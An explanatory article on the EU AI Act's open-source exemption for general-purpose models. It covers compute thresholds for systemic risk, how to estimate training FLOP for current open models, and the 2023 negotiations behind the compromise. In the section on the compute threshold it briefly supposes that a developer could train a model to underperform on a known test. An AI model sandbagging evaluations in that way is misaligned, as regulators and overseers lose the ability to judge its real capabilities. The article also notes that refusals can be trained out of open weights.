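# The EU AI Act's rule for open-source models with systemic risk, and what it suggests about acceptable limits on release

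## What does the AI Act exempt open-source models from?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, it has imposed duties on anyone who supplies the EU market with the kind of large model behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. Developers who publish such a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, mostly paperwork. The exemption does not apply if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps counted to measure training compute). The Act does not ban open release at any level of compute.

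### Weights, and what publishing them does

A trained model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the model's outputs are useful. Anyone with the weights, a description of the model's architecture and enough hardware can run the model.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer then sees the requests, can refuse some of them, and can repair or withdraw the model at any time. A model has open weights if the developer instead posts them for anyone to download. The developer can't undo this release, because deleting the original upload doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines. Those copies work without any contact with the developer, and their owners can train them further, for instance to remove refusals that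 the developer built in.

EU legislators took some account of how providers distribute AI systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. In a recital on new bans, they single out providers "retaining effective control" over a system, for instance through a web interface, as the ones who could track and report misuse. Under the same recital, the corrective measures a provider owes after misuse depend on how it distributed the system, with open-source release given as the example.

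Open source is narrower than open weights because it also depends on the licence. If a developer posts a model's weights "for research use only", the model has open weights but is not open source, so it gets none of the Act's open-source exemptions.

### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and separate open-source exemptions for each. According to the Act's recital 97, quoted in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, models are essential components of systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. For example, a weights file on a download site is a model, while a program that uses that file to rank job applicants is a system.

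The AI Act duties relevant to developers of open-weight models apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much compute. The test has exceptions, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

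The systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, a hundred times higher than the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. The open-source exemption therefore makes a difference almost only for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, because smaller models usually have no model duties to be exempted from and larger ones normally don't qualify for the exemption.

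The Act still applies to developers who give their model's weights away. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the Union by any route, including downloads, and this covers companies established outside the Union. A "provider", in the Act's terms, is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

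### The duties, one by one

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, contains four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must:

- write and update technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, to hand over if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority asks for it;
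- give a second set of documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightholders who have reserved their works from text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Another paragraph of Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the authorities. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The 2026 amendments changed none of these three articles.

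| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Art. 53(1)(a) | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model, Art. 53(1)(b) | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Art. 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Art. 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
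| Cooperation with the authorities, Art. 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU, Art. 54 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, Art. 55 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, Art. 55 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents, Art. 55 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |
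| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure, Art. 55 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The exemption covers only the three entries in bold. Article 53(2) lifts two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative. The law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* gives the same answers in its table of the Article 53 and 54 duties. The Article 55 entries in the third column read "No" because those duties never apply to a model without systemic risk, whatever its licence.

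Even the documentation exemption spares providers less work than it appears to. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on usage. The European Commission says usage information must include at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations, and should cover the technical means for building the model into a system. Much of this would also have been in the documentation for downstream providers. The exemption mainly spares providers from preparing the documentation for the authorities, which covers training, testing, compute and energy use.

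Two separate rules apply once an open-source model counts as having systemic risk. The last sentence of Article 53(2) withdraws the open-source exemption, so the duties it lifted apply again. Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, imposes safety duties "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54, and the exemption never covered these. Without the sentence that withdraws the exemption, the developer of a very large open model would have avoided some documentation and appointing a representative, but would still have had to test the model, mitigate its systemic risks, report incidents and secure it.

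Neither mechanism forbids release. Every entry in the table is a duty for the provider, and none requires it to obtain a permit. The duty to mitigate comes closest to a limit on release, since a provider may identify a risk that it cannot control after publication, but Article 55 does not prohibit publishing in that case.

### The reasons given

The guidelines give two reasons for the exemptions, both taken from recital 102. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that explain the legislators' reasons. The first reason is that models released under a free and open-source licence can contribute to research, innovation and growth in the Union. The second is that a provider who has published the weights, the architecture and the usage information is already highly transparent, so the law can waive some of its transparency paperwork.

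The second reason holds less well for the technical documentation than for some other documents. The documentation must record which tests the developer ran before release and what it found. Outsiders can run their own tests on published weights, but they cannot learn this from the weights. Here the exemption looks more like a way to encourage open development than a recognition that openness already provides the same information.

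Recital 104 of the AI Act explains the limits of the exemption. Releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how its developer complied with copyright law, so all providers must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data. Under the recital, transparency and an open licence are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse providers of models with systemic risk from their obligations.

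The Act removes the open-source exemption for models with systemic risk, so under Articles 53 to 55 an open model in this category has the same duties as a closed one. Recital 104 does not suggest that publishing a powerful model's weights is worse than keeping them closed. The text directly establishes only that open models with systemic risk get no special treatment, and any argument that the rule shows European willingness to restrict open release has to start from there.

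### What counts as free and open-source

Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution" but does not specify the details. The Commission did so in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will follow the guidelines' interpretation when it does.

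If any of the four rights is missing, the exemption falls away. The European Commission understands them as follows:

- **Access:** anyone interested can obtain the model freely, without payment or other restrictions.
- **Use:** the provider does not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or to charge for it.
- **Modification:** anyone can alter the model freely.
- **Distribution:** anyone who has the model can pass it on, changed or unchanged, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author.

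A licence may also require people who redistribute the model to use the same or comparable terms. It does not qualify as open source under the Act if it limits use to non-commercial or research purposes, bans redistribution, requires an additional licence once a product passes some number of monthly users, or requires people to buy separate commercial licences for particular uses. A model can have such a licence even if anyone may download its weights, so open weights alone do not make a model open source in law.

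A provider can take some safety measures and keep the exemption. It may verify who its users are before they download the model, as long as the process does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The licence may also include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict use where there is a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Those terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A provider could presumably prohibit use of its model for weapons design and remain exempt.

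This permission is somewhat unreliable for developers because the guidelines are non-binding and contradict themselves. A few paragraphs earlier, the Commission describes the right of use as allowing no restrictions except those that secure attribution and distribution on comparable terms. The later passage, which grants the permission, is more specific and more likely to guide enforcement.

In practice, verification controls little beyond the first download, because the right of distribution lets a verified user pass the weights to people whom nobody has verified. Even so, the Commission accepts some limits on openness. A developer can ask users for identification before they download a model, and the model still counts as open source under the Act.

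### Money and personal data

The exemption covers only models that are available for free, and the Commission interprets "free" strictly. Following recital 103, it considers other ways of earning money from a model as well as a price on the model itself. It treats a model as monetised if the provider offers it free for academic use but charges for commercial use, requires users to buy support or training before they can get it, or charges for technical services it needs to work. The same applies if the model is hosted only on the provider's own website and users have to pay for access or see paid advertising there.

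The Commission does not count it as monetisation when a company sells optional support, plug-ins or a premium version with advanced features, provided that the open model remains free and usable without them. It also does not count transactions between microenterprises, the smallest class of business in EU law.

If people can obtain or use a model only by letting the provider process their personal data, the Commission's guidelines treat this as monetisation, unless the processing serves only the model's security and brings no commercial gain. The guidelines are stricter than Recital 103 of the AI Act, which also allows the use of personal data to improve compatibility or interoperability. The rule affects user verification, because checking identities means collecting personal data. A provider that verifies downloaders for security and then uses the list for marketing would risk losing its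 exemption.

### The separate exemption for AI systems

Article 2(12) exempts open-source AI systems rather than models, so the provider of a general-purpose model cannot use it to escape Articles 53 to 55. Under it, the regulation "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open source licenses", as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes it. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems or systems that fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency, such as labelling deepfakes).

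The open-source exemption also does little for AI systems. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls it "surprisingly limited". It does not cover the categories of system on which the Act places most of its requirements. Systems outside those categories can go on the market without any requirements, according to the European Commission. An estimate from the time of the original proposal put these at 85% of all systems. The exemption can relieve them of little beyond minor general duties, such as supporting AI literacy among staff.

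Linux Foundation Europe counts four open-source exemptions in the Act. The remaining one, in Article 25(4), exempts people who publish open-source tools and components from having to assist the makers of high-risk systems that use them, or to agree terms with those makers. It explicitly excludes general-purpose models, so their developers can rely only on Articles 53(2) and 54(6).

Article 5 prohibits some AI systems outright, including open-source ones, and the 2026 amendments added to its list. The new bans cover systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them if it markets a system for that purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. The bans apply regardless of how much compute was used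 to train the model.

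## When does an open model lose the exemption?

An open model loses the exemption when it is classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, this happens if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or if the European Commission designates it by a decision of its own. Neither depends on the model's licence or on whether it has been published, so a developer can lose the exemption months before it posts any weights, and is still allowed to post them afterwards.

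### A definition that depends on other models

The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Article 3(65), which the European Commission quotes in its guidelines, limits it to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through products that other companies build on the model.

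High-impact capabilities are ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares a model with other models, so a model doesn't qualify just because it can do a particular dangerous thing. In paragraph 38 of the guidelines, the Commission expects the bar to rise as capabilities increase, rather than stay at a fixed level. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 could fall well short of the bar in 2026 with the same abilities.

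A moving threshold is an odd fit for a law about risk. If a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack in 2024, it can presumably still do so two years later, unless defences have improved. But a moving threshold suits developers of open models, because their models often trail the best closed ones and they can argue that they are not at the frontier.

Under Article 51, technical tools such as benchmarks should establish whether a model has these capabilities, and the Commission is left to specify those tools in delegated acts (secondary legislation that can amend or supplement parts of a law). The Commission notes in its July 2025 guidelines that without such an act, only compute can trigger the presumption, which for a model's original developer means the 10^25 threshold.

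### Notification can come before training

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider whose model meets the threshold to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks also start if "it becomes known" that the model will meet the threshold, which can be long before it does.

Companies have to plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, so the European Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before they start the main pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. If a company decides in January to start a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March, its notification is due within two weeks of that decision, before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must still monitor its compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle.

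The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it. Article 52 does not require the provider to wait for an answer before training or publishing the model. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the provider.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results, preferably with details of the architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider should find it easier to make the case for a model at 1.1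 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 5 × 10^25.

This argument is awkward for a company that notifies the Commission before training. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the company has to forecast that the model it is about to pay for will be less advanced than those.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it presents systemic risks. Paragraph 40 of the guidelines rules out the most obvious defence, which is to point to safety measures, whether planned or already in place. For example, a developer can't avoid the classification by promising to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission would count that training as part of the mitigation that Article 55 requires anyway.

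Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to classify. It is a safety measure, but it also changes what the model can do, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts relevant to a model's capabilities. A developer might therefore have a stronger case if it presents the filtering as evidence of weaker capabilities rather than as a mitigation.

The duties continue to apply while a provider contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, and a model under a qualifying licence would regain the open-source exemption. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

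### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must conclude, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities.

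As adopted in 2024, the annex lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach in the internal market and the number of registered end-users. It presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on that market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. These user counts suit a company that sells access through accounts, but people can download open weights without registering and pass copies on, so even the developer may not know how many businesses run the model. For an open model, the Commission would probably have to rely on the technical criteria.

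A provider's duties for a designated model start when the European Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52(6), reproduced in *Article 52* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. By the end of October 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a list, and there appeared to be no public record of any open model that a provider had notified or the Commission had designated. This is weak evidence that no such model exists, because providers notify the Commission directly and need not announce it.

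### What counts as training compute

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which is more than the main training run. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes:

- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that directly updates the model's parameters;
- the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the developer discarded (if it generates 100 and keeps the best 10, all 100 count);
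- the compute behind any existing weights that the developer merged into the model or started from.

Providers can leave out:

- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- failed experiments and exploratory research that only taught the staff something;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during training;
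- the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another.

The last exclusion matters most for the threshold. A company could spend 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a very large model and then distil much of its ability into a small one, and none of that compute would count towards the small model's total. If the company instead started the small model from the large one's weights, the compute used to produce those weights would count.

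The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pre-training run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider that keeps training a published model could therefore cross the threshold with an update. A later section covers the different rules that apply when someone else modifies the model.

Estimates of training compute only have to be accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could really have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly over the 10^25 threshold.

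### Working the estimate

The Commission accepts two methods. One counts hardware: the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieved. The other counts the operations in the model itself, and for large language models it reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that developers split text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) go into the model's prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the model.

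The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and define P as the total number of parameters. Most of the strongest open models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, P should be the number of parameters active per token, because the others aren't used to process that token. This reading also fits the Commission's more general formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

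Counting only active parameters can put a larger model below the threshold and a smaller one above it, as two older models show. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active per token, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion would have given about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

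Llama 3.1 would not have had the exemption in any case, because Meta's licence requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. The model came out before 2 August 2025, so Meta has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the Act.

The next table applies the formula to the leading open models of autumn 2026. The parameter counts and scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, which takes the scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. The third column gives the number of training tokens at which pre-training alone would reach 10^25 FLOP. The fourth assumes 36 trillion tokens for every model, the highest figure in the Commission's worked examples. Both columns are estimates, and the fourth is an illustration rather than a claim about how the developers trained these models.

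| Model | Parameters, total / active | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Compute at 36 trillion tokens | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 16 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1.05 trillion / 49–52 billion | 32–34 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 34 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 36 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion / 42 billion | 40 trillion | 9.1 × 10^24 | 46 |
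| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion / 40 billion | 42 trillion | 8.6 × 10^24 | 45 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion / 18 billion | 93 trillion | 3.9 × 10^24 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion / 16 billion | 104 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 39 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is probably over the threshold. It would reach it with 16 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The two Flash models are probably under it, since they would need more than two and a half times the 36 trillion tokens in the Commission's largest examples. The other four could fall on either side. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data add to the compute used in pre-training, so a model could finish pre-training at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and still exceed the threshold.

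### Mistral Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is the most interesting case for the EU because its developer is French. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company published them on 29 October. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the company's documents do not show how the model is classified under the Act.

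The hardware method gives a second estimate of the model's compute. Mistral said it trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. Each chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 50% utilisation, the rate the Commission assumes in its examples, 3,800 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 24 days. At 30%, they would need about 41 days. A two-month main training run on the whole cluster would therefore have crossed the threshold at either rate.

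Mistral also kept training the model after the preview. It says three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. Under the guidelines, this compute also counts towards the threshold. If Mistral had used the entire cluster at 50% utilisation, this training would have added almost 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is probably much lower, since reinforcement learning tends to use chips less fully and Mistral may have used only some of them. Even so, a model this close to the threshold could cross it between preview and release.

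Large 4's licence disqualifies it from the open-source exemption. Anyone may download the model, train it further and use it commercially, but according to news.at, a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with such a condition is not open source. Mistral must therefore provide the documentation, however much compute it used to train the model. Its classification as a model with systemic risk would only determine whether Mistral must also meet the safety duties of Article 55.

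### How well compute tracks capability

The scores in the table do not follow the compute estimates closely. GLM-5.3-Flash does about a third as much arithmetic per token as the preview of Large 4, but it scored 42 on the index and the preview scored 38. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 39, while the much larger V4 Pro scored 36. Kimi K3 has by far the most active parameters but came third, behind two models with fewer than half as many. Differences in training data could explain some of this, but GLM-5.3-Flash would have needed almost three times as many tokens as Large 4 to use the same amount of pre-training compute.

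The mismatch is larger in cybersecurity, where the worry about misuse is more concrete. In a chart that Mistral published with the weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score of the open models shown, 57%, on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, which tests whether models can find, reproduce and repair software vulnerabilities. Kimi K3, with more than six times as many active parameters, scored 41%. If the Commission relied on the threshold alone, it would probably regulate Kimi K3 as a systemic risk but not the higher-scoring DeepSeek model.

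How far these models are behind the closed frontier depends on the test. In the Cyber Index results that Tom's Hardware lists, the open MiMo-V2.6-Pro ties with xAI's closed Grok 4.7 at 56, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 53. This makes the gap look smaller than it is, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 lost points for declining some of the tasks. On DeepsecBench, one of the three tests in the index, Astra scored 37% and MiMo 26%. The lag is clearer in general coding. Mistral reports that human graders in a blind comparison preferred Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases, and that Large 4 did at least as well as the open models in the same comparison. These gaps in scores and preferences cannot be converted into a number of months.

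The threshold misses efficient models that stay below 10^25 FLOP, which is more serious because open models are only slightly behind closed ones on some tests. If open models were years behind, the efficient ones would not have the capabilities the Act is about, so missing them would matter little.

### The dispute over the threshold

The European Commission's guidelines describe training compute as "an imperfect proxy" for capability but still the most suitable criterion for now. This remark is about the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, but the reasons also apply to the systemic-risk threshold. Compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily, even before training, when there is no model to run benchmarks on. A developer could also train a model to underperform on a known test, but it is hard to see how it could lower its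 compute without getting a worse model or finding a more efficient method.

The better defence, to my mind, would be that the threshold was never meant to settle the matter alone.

Providers can contest the classification of a model that meets the threshold but doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses. But designation depends on the Commission noticing an efficient model and justifying the decision, and there is no public sign that it has done this for an open model yet.

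Other critics say the threshold is too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators by delegated act, without reopening the whole law, although Parliament or the Council can object. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran a pool of experts on classifying models from September 2024 to June 2025, and JRC (2025) lists six resulting reports, including one on compute thresholds. According to LexisNexis'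 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note put a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria.

That order of priorities favours open developers. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach it, and every other model in the table would need more than 300 trillion. All of them would probably fall outside the presumption, and those with a qualifying licence would regain the exemption. A higher threshold would not catch small, efficient models with strong cyber skills, so the Commission would have to add capability benchmarks or use its power to designate models to cover them.

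## How did European governments reach this compromise?

Negotiators set the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the systemic-risk exception for open models during about three weeks of bargaining in late 2023. Until then, neither Parliament nor the Council, which must both agree before an EU law can pass, had proposed exempting open general-purpose models. Negotiators added the exemption near the end and withheld it from models with systemic risk. According to published estimates, no open model at the time had used enough compute to lose the exemption.

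### Where Parliament and the Council started

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its proposal regulated AI by use. It banned some uses and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, but had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal, the supplier of a pre-trained model only had to cooperate with the companies that built regulated systems from it.

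National governments negotiate in the Council, where a different country holds the presidency every six months. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes how the Council's drafts grew stricter from one presidency to the next. Slovenia wanted to leave general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. In the first half of 2022, France extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose AI that people might use in high-risk settings. The Czech presidency went further, and the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

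The Council's position left the details to a later Commission act and let providers avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses. It did not relax the duties for open models, and its definition of a general-purpose system covered any system with generally applicable functions, however the provider supplied it, "including as open source software".

Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023. It introduced the term "foundation model", roughly what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model, and placed duties on every provider of one. Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any risks they could not remove. Parliament exempted open-source AI components in general but expressly excluded foundation models, so the developer of a small open model would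 have had the same duties as OpenAI would for GPT-4.

Open-source developers and advocates, including GitHub and Hugging Face, responded in July with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. Open Future, a think tank that also signed the paper, later summarised the paper's principles in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). All models would have one set of duties on documentation and transparency. More advanced models, often from companies that can afford the compliance costs, would have a second set. Research and development would have none. This summary separates ordinary models from advanced ones, and open models can be in either group.

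### The revolt of November 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle their differences in closed meetings called trilogues. At one on 2 and 3 October, the Commission verbally proposed "a two-tier compromise solution" for models, according to a press report quoted in Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*. Open Future thought the idea resembled the July paper. By late October, negotiators had provisionally backed the two-tier approach. A news agency report in Gulf News cited people familiar with the talks as saying the aim was to constrain the biggest systems without overburdening new startups. Parliament accepted that it would not get the same duties for every foundation model.

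Some of the firms most likely to fall into the upper tier disliked it. In an October lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked legislators to reject a proposed tier for "general purpose systems at scale" and warned that the thresholds might be poor proxies for risk.

Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft in early November that proposed transparency duties for every provider. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Mangin reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* that Spain also wanted to abolish the exemptions for open-source models. It is unclear which exemptions he meant, since Parliament's own open-source exemptions already excluded foundation models. Either way, Spain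 was taking a strict position on open models at this point.

The talks broke down on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for any foundation models at a technical meeting of the Council. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Within ten days the three governments had set out their position in a joint paper, which Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) made public. They wanted codes of conduct instead of legal duties, and no sanctions at first. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model. In a passage that TechInformed quotes, the governments argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself".

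This demand covered open and closed models alike. If the three governments had won, the Act would have contained no duties for models, so open models would have needed no exemption.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied their governments on the rules, according to sources who spoke to Foo, a Reuters reporter. Kohn and van Neerven say the three governments changed course because of pressure from national AI companies, and that Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared being at a disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

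France's reversal is the more striking one. France itself had extended duties to general-purpose AI when it held the Council presidency in 2022. Mistral was founded in April 2023, and by November France was leading the opposition. The timing doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change, and the government had its own reason to worry. Briganti (2024), in *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, describes France as determined that Europe not fall behind in AI as it had with the internet and social platforms.

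Mistral had become known for publishing its models' weights, whereas Aleph Alpha sold access to closed models, so an exemption for open-source models would have helped Mistral but not Aleph Alpha's main business. Both companies would have benefited from lighter rules for all models, which is what the three governments asked for. The lobbying is therefore good evidence that Paris and Berlin wanted to protect their AI companies, but weaker evidence that they wanted to protect open release.

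### From the Commission's compromise to the deal

On 19 November, the Commission circulated a compromise text that kept two tiers but softened them. All providers would document their models with model cards. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Commission proposed to identify by compute at first, would have extra monitoring duties. Codes of practice would help companies comply. The text did not mention sanctions.

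Nine days later, the Spanish presidency sent national ambassadors a fuller draft with a covering note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the final figure. The presidency also asked whether governments "could accept an exemption" for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Within about two weeks, Spain had moved from abolishing exemptions to offering one that already excluded models with systemic risk.

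The ambassadors finished preparing their negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023). The record does not include any government's answer to the question about open source.

The last trilogue began on 6 December. A draft from that day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted open-source models from the whole regulation except the copyright and training-data duties and "Article D", which covered systemic risk. Square brackets in the clause show that some details were still open. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on models after a first session of 22 hours. It was close to the Commission's compromise, as Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported, and the codes would complement the legal duties instead of replacing them. The negotiators then spent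 another day and a half on other matters, mainly police use of facial recognition and similar technology, before announcing a deal on the whole Act.

Between 28 November and the deal, four things changed in the rules for models:

- The threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.
- The duty to evaluate a model, which the November draft imposed on every provider, now applied only to models with systemic risk.
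- A second automatic trigger disappeared. In November, a model with 10,000 registered business users in the Union would also have had to go through the systemic-risk procedure, whatever its compute. In the deal, user numbers became only a criterion for designation.
- The exemption for open-source models went from a question to governments into the text.

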